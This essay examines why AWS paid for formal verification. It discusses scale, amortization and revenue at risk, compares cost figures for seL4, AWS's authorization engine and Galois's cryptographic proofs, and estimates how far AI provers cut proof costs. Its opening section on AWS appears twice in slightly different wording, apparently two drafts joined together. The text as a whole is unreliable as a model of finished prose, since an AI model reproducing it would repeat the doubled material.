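# Scale, amortization and revenue at risk as economic conditions for formal verification

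## What Amazon Web Services proved, and why its scale is said to explain it

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud-computing business, which rents out computers, storage and databases over the internet. A component called the authorization engine decides whether to allow each request to AWS, such as a customer's program asking to read a file or start a machine. In AWS's *An unexpected discovery* (2024), Byron Cook, who founded the company's Automated Reasoning Group in 2015, put the traffic at over 1.2 billion requests a second. In early 2024, AWS replaced the engine, which had been running for more than a decade, with a new one that it had formally verified. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the steps, that a program or design meets a written specification in every case the specification covers.

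Most software engineers rely on testing and code review. Formal verification has a reputation among them for requiring so much effort, even for small pieces of code, that only fields such as avionics and medical systems can justify it. AWS paid for proofs anyway. The common explanation is that one proof covers an enormous volume of traffic, and a security failure would threaten the revenue the company depends on.

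### One rule, from specification to proof

Customers control access by writing policies. A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies a user an action on a resource, sometimes under a condition. One statement might let a user named Eve read and write photos in her own folder, while a statement in another policy denies her all actions when she connects from outside the office. The engine takes the policies and the request and returns explicit deny, allow, or, when no statement matches, implicit deny. According to AWS's public documentation, an explicit deny in any policy overrides any allow.

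A specification makes a sentence like that exact. It is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must and must not do. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, a paper they presented in May 2025, wrote theirs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and its core has three branches. If any matching statement is a deny, the answer is explicit deny. Otherwise, if any matching statement is an allow, the answer is allow. Otherwise the answer is implicit deny. The team then stated the documented rule as a separate claim about this specification:

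> For every list of policies P, every request r and every statement s in P: if s matches r and s is a deny, then Evaluate(P, r) = ExplicitDeny.

Each test covers one list of policies and one request, and there are infinitely many possible lists. A proof can instead start from an arbitrary list. If some statement s matches the request and is a deny, then s satisfies the condition on the first branch, which requires a matching deny, so the answer is explicit deny. This argument doesn't depend on how many policies there are or what else they contain, so it holds for every list.

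For longer claims, Dafny passes most of the work to a solver, a program that decides automatically whether a logical formula can be true. Dafny gives the solver a formula describing a counterexample to the claim, here some P, r and s such that s is a matching deny and the answer is something other than explicit deny. If the solver establishes that the formula can't be true, the claim holds. Sometimes the solver can't decide, and an engineer has to write out intermediate steps by hand.

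Chakarov and colleagues proved 52 claims of this kind about the specification, which is short but slow. They separately proved that each part of the longer, faster program that AWS runs returns the same value as the matching part of the specification on every input. AWS can therefore reason about the simpler specification while running the faster program.

None of this shows that the specification describes the right behaviour, which for a replacement engine meant the same behaviour as the old one. For that, the team had to rely on testing. Early tests found 13 differences between the draft specification and the old engine. Later, when AWS ran both engines side by side on live traffic, seven more mismatches appeared, all caused by the specification rather than the proofs or tools. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the proofs simple, but the old engine kept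 them, so the two occasionally gave different answers. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 live requests before AWS switched over. The team also tested, but did not prove correct, the compiler that turns the Dafny code into the Java that AWS runs.

Model checking is a lighter technique. An engineer describes a design as a set of states and permitted steps and writes down a property that must always hold. A program then checks every state the design can reach for one that breaks the property. For the deny rule, a model checker could try every combination of, say, two policies and three users. It would catch any mistake within those limits, but engineers would have to judge whether larger cases behave the same way.

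AWS engineers have used TLA+, a language for specifying designs, since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes how they checked the design of DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data across several data centres. The model checker found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed this bug, and the shortest sequence that triggered it was 35 steps long.

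### What else AWS has verified

AWS has applied these methods to a good deal more than the authorization engine, and the guarantees differ a lot in strength.

- Storage and database designs, from 2011. Besides DynamoDB, AWS model-checked the index of its storage service S3 before a 2020 change that lets readers always see the latest write, as Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, recount. The guarantee covers the design. The code can still depart from it.
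- Boot code and network designs, by 2018. For the code that starts its data-centre machines, AWS used model checking to establish memory safety, meaning that the program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. In AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018), Yannick Moy quotes an AWS list for 2017 that also includes network designs and cryptographic protocols.
- Cedar, a language in which customers write their own access rules, 2023. The team proved security properties of a reference version and then tested the production version against it.
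- Cryptography, in stages. By 2021 AWS had proofs of memory safety and functional correctness (the right output for every input) for two standard algorithms, AES-256-GCM and SHA-384. In May 2026 AWS (2026) presented proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. For the hand-written assembly code the proofs cover functional correctness, memory safety and running times that leak no secrets. For the parts in the language C, AWS lists only memory safety and type safety. The library that contains ML-KEM performs billions of operations a day, according to *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*.
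- The virtualization layer, 2025–2026. This software lets many customers share one physical computer and keeps them apart. AWS announced proofs for its core component in December 2025, and the component reached general use in June 2026, as InfoQ (2026) reported. The proofs establish that no unauthorized party can read or change a customer's private data, that operations behave as specified, and that the code is free of runtime errors.

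The last item is the most ambitious. AWS's descriptions of it vary, and the narrower one is safer to rely on. The announcement to researchers, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, claims correct behaviour for all operations. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, written at the launch, limits the verified part to the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and adds that the proofs assume the compiler and hardware are correct.

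### The economic argument in four steps

People usually give the economic explanation in a sentence. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof costs about the same however often the verified code runs.
2. AWS runs the same code under the same specification for all its customers, so one proof covers all their requests.
3. A security failure in that code would threaten AWS's main income.
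4. So a proof pays for itself at AWS, and may not pay at a company with less traffic, more varied code or less to lose.

This is a reconstruction, and both AWS's critics and its admirers tend to assert only parts of it. Moy, whose company sells proof tools, thought in 2018 that AWS's unique security challenges justified a strong investment in security. He also pointed out that many other companies depend on complex software, and that AWS differed from them in how much it had invested in proof.

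The first premise holds because a proof about every request covers the trillionth request as well as the first. But the premise only concerns running the code. Changing the code or the specification means redoing part of the proof, and AWS changes its software constantly.

The second premise fits the authorization engine well. Customers' policies differ widely, but policies are inputs, and the proof covers all inputs. Traffic is uniform here in the sense that all requests run through the same code under the same specification. S3 is a harder case for the argument. It handles over 150 million requests a second, by Cook's 2024 figures, so too little traffic can hardly be the obstacle, yet AWS's published work on S3 consists mostly of model-checked designs and heavy testing. S3 also contains over 300 separate services. Saidi gives the virtualization component's small code base as a reason why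 verifying it was feasible at all, and I suspect the same isn't true of S3. A full proof therefore requires a small enough code base as well as scale.

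## What Amazon Web Services proved, and why its scale is said to explain it

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out computers, storage and databases over the internet. Its authorization engine decides whether to allow each request made to AWS, such as a customer's program asking to read a file or start a machine. In AWS's *An unexpected discovery* (2024), Byron Cook, who founded the company's Automated Reasoning Group in 2015, put the traffic at over 1.2 billion requests a second. Early in 2024, AWS replaced the engine, which had been running for more than a decade, with a new one that it had formally verified. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the steps, that a program or design meets a written specification in every case the specification covers.

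Most software engineers rely on testing and code review. Formal verification has a reputation among them for requiring so much effort for so little code that only fields such as avionics and medical systems can justify it. AWS paid for proofs anyway. The common explanation is that one proof covers an enormous volume of traffic, and that a security failure would threaten the revenue the company depends on.

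### One rule, from specification to proof

Customers control access by writing policies. A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies a user an action on a resource, sometimes under a condition. For example, one statement might let a user named Eve read and write photos in her own folder, while a statement in another policy denies her all access when she connects from outside the office. The engine takes the policies and the request and returns explicit deny, allow, or, if no statement matches, implicit deny. According to AWS's public documentation, an explicit deny in any policy overrides any allow.

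A specification makes a sentence like that exact. It is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must and must not do. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, a paper they presented in May 2025, wrote theirs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and its core has three branches. If any matching statement is a deny, the answer is explicit deny. Otherwise, if any matching statement is an allow, the answer is allow. Otherwise the answer is implicit deny. The team then stated the documented rule as a separate claim about this specification:

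> For every list of policies P, every request r and every statement s in P: if s matches r and s is a deny, then Evaluate(P, r) = ExplicitDeny.

A test checks one request against one list of policies, and the number of possible lists is unlimited. A proof can instead start from an arbitrary list. Suppose some statement s in it matches the request and is a deny. The condition on the first branch is that a matching deny exists, so it holds, and the answer is explicit deny. This argument covers every list because it does not depend on how many policies there are or what else they contain.

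For longer claims, Dafny passes most of the work to a solver, a program that decides automatically whether a logical formula can be true. Dafny gives the solver a formula stating that a counterexample exists, meaning some P, r and s such that s is a matching deny but the answer is not explicit deny. If the solver establishes that this formula can't be true, the claim holds. Sometimes the solver can't decide, and an engineer has to write out intermediate steps by hand.

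Chakarov and colleagues proved 52 claims of this kind about the specification. The program that actually runs is faster than the specification but more intricate. The team separately proved that each part of the program returns the same value as the matching part of the specification on every input. AWS can therefore run the program and reason about the simpler specification.

None of this shows that the specification describes the right behaviour. The new engine had to behave the same as the old one, and the team had to rely on testing to check that it did. Early tests found 13 differences between the draft specification and the old engine. When AWS later ran both engines side by side on live traffic, it found seven more, all caused by the specification rather than the proofs or the tools. In one case the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the proofs simple, but the old engine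 kept them, so the two occasionally gave different answers. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 live requests before AWS switched over. The team also tested, but did not prove correct, the compiler that turns the Dafny code into the Java that AWS runs.

Model checking is a lighter technique. An engineer describes a design as a set of states and permitted steps and writes down a property that must always hold. A program then checks the property in every state the design can reach. For the deny rule, a model checker could enumerate every combination of, say, two policies and three users. It would catch any mistake within those limits, but engineers would have to judge whether larger cases behave the same way.

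AWS engineers have used TLA+, a language for specifying designs, since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes how they checked the design of DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data across several data centres. The model checker found that a sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest example was 35 steps long, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed the bug.

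### What else AWS has verified

AWS has applied these methods well beyond the authorization engine, and the guarantees differ a lot in strength.

- Storage and database designs, from 2011. Besides DynamoDB, AWS model-checked the index of its storage service S3 for a 2020 change that lets readers always see the latest write, as Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, recount. The guarantee covers the design. The code can still depart from it.
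- Boot code and network designs, by 2018. For the code that starts its data-centre machines, AWS used model checking to establish memory safety, meaning that the program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. In AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018), Yannick Moy quotes an AWS list for 2017 that also includes network designs and cryptographic protocols.
- Cedar, a language for writing access rules, 2023. The team proved security properties of a reference version and then tested the production version against it.
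- Cryptography, in stages. By 2021 AWS had proofs of memory safety and functional correctness (the right output for every input) for its code for two standard algorithms, AES-256-GCM and SHA-384. In May 2026 AWS (2026) presented proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. For the assembly code the proofs cover functional correctness, memory safety and running times that don't depend on secrets. For the parts in the language C, AWS lists only memory safety and type safety. The library that contains ML-KEM performs billions of operations a day, according to *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*.
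- The virtualization layer, 2025–2026. This software lets many customers share one physical computer and keeps them apart. AWS announced proofs for its core component in December 2025, and the component reached general use in June 2026, as InfoQ (2026) reported. The proofs establish that no unauthorized party can read or change a customer's private data, that operations behave as specified, and that the code is free of runtime errors.

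The virtualization work is the most ambitious, and AWS's descriptions of it vary. The announcement to researchers, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, claims that all operations behave correctly. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, written at the launch, limits the verified part to the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and adds that the proofs assume a correct compiler and correct hardware. Saidi's narrower description is safer to rely on.

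### The economic argument, spelled out

People usually give the economic explanation in a sentence. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof costs about the same however often the verified code runs.
2. AWS runs the same code under the same specification for all its customers, so one proof covers all their requests.
3. A security failure in that code would threaten AWS's main income.
4. So a proof pays for itself at AWS, and may not pay at a company with less traffic, more varied code or less to lose.

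The numbered argument is a reconstruction. In 2018 Moy, whose company sells proof tools, made a claim close to part of it, that AWS has unique security challenges that justify a strong investment. He also pointed out that many other organizations depend on complex software, and that AWS stood out for how much it had invested in formal verification.

The first premise holds because a proof about every request covers the trillionth as well as the first. But the premise only concerns running the code. Changing the code or the specification means redoing part of the proof, and AWS changes its software constantly.

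The second premise fits the authorization engine well. Customers' policies differ wildly, but policies are inputs, and the proof covers all inputs. Traffic is uniform in this sense when all requests run through the same code under the same specification. S3 is a harder case because it handles over 150 million requests a second, by Cook's 2024 figures, yet the work that Cook, Brooker and Desai describe on it consists of model-checked designs and heavy testing. S3 also contains over 300 services, whereas Saidi gives the virtualization component's small code base as one reason verifying it was feasible. High traffic is therefore not enough to get a system a full proof unless its code is also small enough.

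Scale also makes rare failures common, an effect the four steps leave out. At a billion requests a second, an error with a one-in-a-million chance happens a thousand times a second. *Project C2* (Brooker 2026) reports that AWS saw such errors a few times a second in 2015 and now sees them thousands of times a second. Brooker is writing about bugs that lose data or take systems offline, which he separates from the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. His point is therefore a reason to expect larger losses from outages (the yearly probability of a failure multiplied by the money it would cost), but it is little evidence about breaches.

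The conclusion also assumes, without support from the premises, that cheaper methods would let through failures that a proof would stop. The DynamoDB bug is decent evidence that model checking catches failures that ordinary testing misses. The AWS engineers who reported it in 2015 also rejected the idea that formal methods are worth the cost only in special fields. They had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and colleagues at every level of seniority had got useful results within two to three weeks of starting to learn it. That is a good argument for model checking at ordinary companies, but it leaves open whether full proofs of code would be worth the cost there.

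### What AWS itself says about value and funding

For over a decade, AWS staff have claimed good returns. The 2015 article reports "good return on investment", Cook wrote in 2018 of "good value for the investment made", and Brooker and Desai report "excellent returns". These are judgements by people who built or ran the programme, and they include no figures.

AWS authors do discuss amortization, which means spreading an up-front cost over all the uses, customers or years that benefit from it. Cook argued in 2018 that the human effort of a proof before launch is "amortized over the lifetime of the system", and that maintaining the proof afterwards takes more effort than finding it did. Brooker and Desai spread the effort of writing a specification over the several jobs it can do, from checking a design to monitoring the running system. Neither argument divides the cost by the number of requests.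 Cook comes closest when he remarks that at the engine's scale every microsecond saved helps AWS's costs, but that is an argument about speed.

Cook attributes the funding to customer demand. Moy quotes him from a 2018 talk: "Proof is an accelerator for adoption." Cook said some customers valued the guarantees enough to justify moving to AWS. In 2024 he described a cycle in which AWS finds it easier to justify "ever-larger investments" in improving the tools as more teams adopt them, and better tools bring more adoption. He said more proofs also make the cloud more attractive to the customers who care most about security. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning* (February 2026), he said customers ask for the work "and thus it gets funded", which he says was not true at his previous employers. AWS now also sells the method. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight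 uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a preview service that checks the actions of customers' AI agents against rules the customers have approved.

The third premise concerns income that a breach would drive away, rather than income that proofs bring in. None of AWS's authors estimates what a breach would cost or gives lost revenue as the reason for a proof. The engineers who rebuilt the authorization engine over four years did so because, by 2019, they were finding it hard to convince themselves that complex changes were safe to deploy, and they wanted to keep improving the engine without disrupting existing customers. Revenue at risk may well have influenced the executives who approved the money, but that is an outsider's inference.

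None of these publications gives a budget for automated reasoning, AWS's name for its use of software that searches for and checks proofs, or a measured return on it. The closest figure is Moy's count of more than 20 people in Cook's group in 2018. Testing the economic argument therefore requires four estimates: the up-front cost of a proof, its yearly upkeep, the number of uses that share the cost, and the expected loss that the proof prevents. A reader can use these to calculate the proof's cost per use and its break-even point, the level of use or prevented loss at which the benefit equals the cost. The same calculation works for a bank, a railway or an AI developer, and the result can be compared with the cost of more thorough testing.

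## Estimating what a proof costs to make and keep

The up-front cost of a proof is the one-time cost of specifying, proving and launching a verified component. Upkeep is the yearly cost of keeping the proof valid as the code and its specification change. Hardly anyone publishes either figure in money. A handful of projects do report person-years, line counts or calendar time, and these support a rough estimate as long as the reader knows which costs each figure includes. The costs arise in roughly this order:

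1. Specification. Engineers work out what the program should do and write it down in a formal language. If the program replaces an older one, they have to reconstruct the old behaviour first.
2. Proof. They show that the program meets the specification. This can mean rewriting the program in a form that suits proof, and it can mean building proof tools.
3. Deployable code. A language that suits proofs is seldom the one a company runs in production, so someone has to translate the verified program without making it slow or unreadable.
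4. Testing the specification against reality, which no proof can do.
5. Upkeep, for as long as the software runs.

### What seL4 cost per line

seL4 is a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, and the designers of a microkernel keep that part as small as they can. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian laboratory, finished a proof that seL4's C code does what its specification allows and nothing else. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the team's own summary, gives 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500, and 200,000 lines of handwritten proof. It puts the whole effort, from design to verification, at about 25 person-years.

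The best breakdown comes from Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, who count 22.7 person-years:

| Item | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the detailed design meets the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code meets the detailed design | 3 |
| Proof tools, libraries and language frameworks | 9 |

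The two proofs together took five times as much effort as the kernel itself. In the larger one, 80% of the effort went into invariants, properties that must hold before and after every kernel operation, such as every entry in a certain table pointing to a valid object. Adding one invariant means proving that every operation preserves it. If the numbers of operations and invariants both grow with the code, the amount of proof grows with their product. That fits a rule of thumb from a member of the seL4 team, in microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), that effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size.

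The half person-year for specifications is probably too low, because the team counted later revisions as proof work. The abstract specification took four months to write, but the first proof led to about 300 changes in it and 200 in the detailed design. About half of these changes corrected mistakes in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier.

Papers that convert person-years into dollars per line give several prices for the same kernel. Klein's earlier paper, *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, gives about $700, and the 2014 paper gives $362. The last column below shows the yearly cost per person that each price implies for 8,700 lines.

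| Price per line | Person-years counted | Source | Implied cost of a person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | 25, everything including abandoned work | Klein | $244,000 |
| under $350 | 12, the kernel's own verification | Klein | up to $254,000 |
| $362 | 22.7, everything including tools | Klein and colleagues | $139,000 |
| $127 | 8, an estimate for a new, similar kernel | Klein and colleagues | $138,000 |

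The two papers' figures for the work, 22.7 and 25 person-years, differ by only about 10%. The price halved mainly because the later paper seems to use a rate per person-year that is a little over half the earlier one, though a different line count could explain part of the drop.

The 2016 blog post puts the cost at under $400 a line "not counting one-off investments into tools and proof libraries". But the 2014 paper it cites says that its figure of $362 a line covers all 22.7 person-years, including nine spent on tools. Without the tools, the total is 13.7 person-years, or about $218 a line at the paper's own rate.

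All of these prices are lower than $1,000 a line, the industry's rule of thumb for certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. Even level 7, the highest, does not require a formal link between the design and the code. The comparison somewhat favors seL4, because the $1,000 covers evaluation and certification as well as engineering. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair" for that reason and because the Common Criteria mostly concern security properties.

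Person-years are a safer unit than dollars for later estimates, and readers can multiply them by local salaries. At $250,000 per person-year, close to Klein's implied rate, seL4 cost about $5.7 million including its tools and $3.4 million excluding them. The $2 million estimate for a new kernel assumes that the team already has the tools and experience.

### The authorization engine: four years and no headcount

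Chakarov and colleagues report that the new AWS engine took four years, with a third of the effort going to specification, proof and implementation, a third to compilation and a third to testing. They give no headcount, person-years or budget. The paper has 38 authors, eight of whom list an affiliation outside Amazon, but it doesn't show how long each of them worked on the project, so any total depends on an assumed team size. An average of five full-time people would make 20 person-years, or $5 million at the rate above, and an average of twenty would make 80 person-years, or $20 million.

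The verified implementation has 2,751 lines, and the specification and proofs have 11,570. Another 1,557 lines describe how the Java library behaves, which the proofs assume to be correct. The reported ratio of specification and proof to implementation is 5 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 for the first version of seL4. One reason for the difference is that a solver did much of the reasoning in the engine's proofs, whereas the seL4 team wrote almost all of its proof by hand.

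The paper itemizes only small amounts of effort, all for the specification. When the project began, Dafny had no compiler to Java, so the team couldn't run a Dafny specification against the old engine's tests. Engineers spent about two months writing a temporary copy of the specification in Scala so they could test it. They also had to write their own test-input generators, because a random request almost never matches a random policy, and the engine then denies it immediately. After about three person-months, the tests exercised 83% of the instructions.

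Compilation took a third of the effort because the standard Dafny compiler produced Java that was slow and hard to read. The people who ran the old engine weren't Dafny experts, and they wanted to review the code before trusting it. So the team wrote a second compiler, which accepts only a restricted part of Dafny and produces Java that looks handwritten. They tested it by comparing its results with the standard compiler's on randomly generated programs, and fixed several bugs they found. Much of this effort resembles the nine person-years spent on seL4's tools, because a second project of the same kind could reuse the compiler.

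Testing took the last third of the project. AWS compared the two engines on live traffic throughout 2023, starting with 0.1% of requests and working up to all of them, through eight versions. After the switch, it ran the old engine behind the new one for a month. AWS could make 10^15 comparisons because, at a billion requests a second, they take under twelve days of full traffic. A service with a thousand requests a second would need more than 30,000 years. It would receive rare inputs far less often, so its developers could stop testing much earlier, but they would then know less about its specification.

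### Two cryptographic algorithms in nine person-months

Proofs can be much cheaper than this. Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, proved AWS's code for AES-256-GCM and SHA-384 correct. Dodds (2022), in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*, puts the work at about nine person-months for experienced engineers, which is roughly $190,000 at the rate above.

Several of AWS's costs for the authorization engine were small or absent here. Published standards describe what each algorithm should compute, so nobody had to reconstruct a specification from old code. Galois verified the existing program, so there was nothing to translate. It also used tools it had developed over two decades, and the nine person-months don't include the work of building them. But Dodds reports that existing code is dramatically harder to verify than code written with proof in mind, because engineers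 have layered dozens or hundreds of optimizations onto it. Each optimization needs its own small argument that the faster code still gives the same answer.

| | seL4 | Authorization engine | Two algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported effort | 22.7 person-years | four years, headcount unknown | about 9 person-months |
| Specification | written with the kernel | reconstructed from the old engine | published standards |
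| Tools | 9 person-years, included | new compiler, included | two decades of work, excluded |
| Deployable code | C written by hand from the design | Java from the new compiler | existing code |

A company planning a proof should look for the case that its own project resembles. Averaging the three would be meaningless.

### Why estimates go wrong

Even with a good comparison, the estimate may be far off. Dodds reports that a small number of difficult proof steps account for the overwhelming share of the cost. Solvers handle the routine steps, and the rest need a person who understands both the code and the tool. Suppose a proof has 190 steps that take half a day each and ten that take twenty days each. The hard steps then take 200 of the 295 total days. A planner who spots only five of them and treats the others as routine will estimate just under 200 days for the whole proof. According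 to Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, an account of trying to sell such projects to clients, it is hard to tell beforehand which lines of code will cause trouble.

Small changes to the theorem can also add a lot of work. For the AWS algorithms, Galois proved one version of the main theorems for a fixed set of key sizes and another for keys of any size. The second took almost as much work again, though the two seem nearly identical. Galois cites only "technical reasons". A likely reason is that when the size is fixed, the number of times each loop runs is known, so a tool can write out every pass and hand the result to a solver. When the size is arbitrary, someone has to find a property that holds on every pass and prove that each pass preserves it.

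Clients usually can't foresee this, because they can't read the theorem. For the AWS algorithms, Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats on what the proofs do and don't establish. If a client asks late in the project to have one caveat removed, the extra work may amount to a second project. It is sensible to agree on the caveats before the price, and to treat any early quotation as a range with a high upper end.

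### Upkeep

Klein and colleagues say they cannot put a general figure on upkeep, but they do report what particular changes to seL4 cost:

| Change to seL4 | Time to write | Time to re-prove |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call combining existing ones | 1 day | under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
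| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | not given | about 1 person-year |

The change in the last row touched less than 5% of the code, but it made the kernel create and delete these permissions while sending a message, which broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on. Re-proving the kernel took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The effort a change requires therefore depends mostly on how many invariants it disturbs, and the number of lines changed is a poor guide.

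These figures allow a rough estimate of upkeep for a hypothetical year with ten small optimizations at three days each, four new independent features at a quarter of a person-month each, and one change as deep as the reply permissions. The optimizations take about 1.4 person-months, the features one, and the deep change twelve. The total is 1.2 person-years, or 11% of the 11 person-years that the two proofs took. Without the deep change, it falls to 0.2 person-years. Keeping a component verified therefore takes much less work once its basic concepts stop changing. A company can also subtract the work it no longer spends on fixing implementation bugs. The seL4 team reports that these fixes, normally a frequent kind of change, stopped once the proof was done.

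Proofs that rely on solvers fail in a different way. A solver searches for an argument, and an irrelevant change elsewhere in the code can alter the search so that it runs out of time. While AWS was building the engine, most changes to the code or environment broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployments by up to 14 days. Chakarov and colleagues responded by running all proofs in one standard cloud environment and blocking changes that made proofs much less stable. They also rewrote the worst proofs so that the solver had less to search for. This lengthened the string-handling module's proof from 300 lines to 1,100, and across the project the number of unstable proof steps fell from 41 to 4. The longer proof was cheaper to maintain, which is another reason to distrust line counts as a measure of cost.

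Upkeep also includes engineering unrelated to logic. AWS's cryptographic proofs run automatically whenever the code changes, generally with a limit of under an hour. Large proofs can take several hours, so Galois has to split them into parts that run in parallel, or speed up the tool. In one deployment, the checks had run for more than four years over hundreds of code changes when Dodds wrote. Many small changes needed no new proof, but some did, and the failing proof then blocked the release until someone with scarce skills repaired it.

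### What AI-written proofs cost

Nearly all the figures above reflect people writing proofs by hand or steering solvers. Language models now do much of that work. They suit it unusually well because a proof checker rejects any wrong proof, so nobody has to trust the model. The open questions are how often models find a proof and how much that costs.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) gives the clearest prices. It contains 849 proof tasks from open-source Rust systems verified with a tool called Verus. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $13.65 and took about 15 minutes per task. Many of the tasks come with helper lemmas, intermediate claims that the original engineers found useful. On the 460 tasks whose original proof used them, removing the lemmas cut the model's success rate only from 92% to 87%, but raised the cost to about $52 and the time to 31 minutes per task. Even if all 849 tasks cost $52 each,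 the total would be about $44,000, less than a fifth of a person-year at the rate used above.

Smaller problems cost less to prove, but the hard ones still account for most of the cost. In *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026), an agent's model fees averaged $0.36 per proof obligation on one benchmark and $1.03 on another, while the medians were $0.07 and $0.37. Means three to five times the medians imply that a minority of obligations accounted for most of the fees, as Dodds found with human engineers.

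AI provers' success rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of the spread comes from differences in set-up. At the low end, *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six freely downloadable models one attempt each at 100 theorems in Coq, an interactive proof system. The best model proved 12, and three proved none. On seL4, the AI prover in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) proved 341 of 660 important theorems. That wouldn't necessarily halve the cost, because the theorems it missed may well be the ones that took people longest to prove.

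At the high end, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 whole lemmas to prove, let it see the checker's error messages, and allowed up to thirty attempts. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. Single lemmas there can take an expert hours or days. Earlier Coq provers had proved between 12% and 48% of their targets, which were mostly easier. However, Iris is public, so the model may have seen human proofs of some of these lemmas during training. More importantly, people had already decided which lemmas to prove, whereas in seL4 the expensive part was finding the right invariants.

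*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) measured that harder part by removing the supporting proofs from six finished Verus projects in stages. At the first level, the agent has to supply one missing lemma. At the last, it gets only the code, its specification and the underlying definitions, and has to invent every intermediate step. A separate checker rejects any attempt that changes the code or weakens the specification. With $5 per attempt, the strongest agent solved the last level for 52 of 60 sampled targets. Successful proofs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rarely reproduced the lemmas that the original engineers used.

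The same agent could reliably solve only 35% of the levels because its failures fall mainly on a few enormous targets, the longest of which has 894 levels. Most targets have only a handful. So an agent can now prove a modest component from its specification alone for a few dollars. Agents remain unreliable on large, tangled components, which accounted for most of the cost of human labor.

These results are also relevant to upkeep, though none of the studies measured it directly. Repairing a lemma broken by a small code change seems similar to an early level, where agents do best, while re-proving a kernel after a change like seL4's reply permissions seems similar to a late one. AI therefore probably reduces the cost of routine upkeep by more than the cost of deep redesigns.

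Reports on whole projects are more dramatic and less reliable. *Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) describes how AI agents at Bullish, a trading company, removed all 26 remaining unproved assumptions from a proof about its version of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data in agreement. This took 17 active hours. Falda calculates a roughly 60-fold saving per assumption, but the baseline is his own team's earlier effort. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports directing a group of agents that produced over 320,000 lines of machine-checked proof in 37 days. He says nobody can derive a cost per theorem from his records because he paid by subscription. He also measured how much verification added to the cost of the work, but withdrew the figure the same day when another run changed it by a factor of 52.

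Hickey also measured his own time, and was engaged for about 37 hours over just under five days, or nearly eight hours a day. He reviewed no proofs and spent his time on designs, decisions and the wording of what the agents should prove. This was a large saving, because the work would once have needed a team, but it still took one expert working full time.

### If the proofs were free

The authorization engine shows how far such savings can reach. Its effort split into three equal parts: specification, proof and implementation; compilation; and testing. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the fractions of each part that remain after AI has helped, then

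> remaining effort = (*a* + *b* + *c*) / 3.

Suppose AI did the whole first part for nothing. Then *a* is 0, the others are still 1, and two-thirds of the effort remains. Total effort falls by only a third, even though the first part includes the specification and the implementation as well as the proofs. Further cuts have to come from the other two parts:

| Assumption | *a* | *b* | *c* | Effort remaining |
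|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proofs are free, and they were half of the first part | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| The whole first part is free | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Compilation also halves and testing falls by a quarter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 42% |
| The same, but people still do a fifth of the first part | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 48% |

The fractions for compilation and testing are guesses, but the direction is reasonable. Writing a compiler is programming, which AI agents do well, and they might also prove the compiler correct, which AWS did not do. Hickey's agents produced a verified compiler within a week, although it translates a small language to a small set of instructions. Agents would speed up only part of the testing. They can write input generators and find the cause of a mismatch, which would reduce the three person-months that AWS spent early on. They can't make rare requests arrive sooner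 in live traffic, so the months of running two engines side by side would shrink much less.

The engine is an unfavourable case for AI because AWS was replacing a system that customers already relied on, and the new one had to match it. seL4 had no predecessor to match. Excluding work on tools, its proofs took 11 of 13.7 person-years, so automating them completely would have removed about 80% of the effort. The saving might be similar for the cryptographic algorithms, since the standards and the code already existed. These differences affect which companies should consider a proof, since a lower up-front cost lowers the break-even point.

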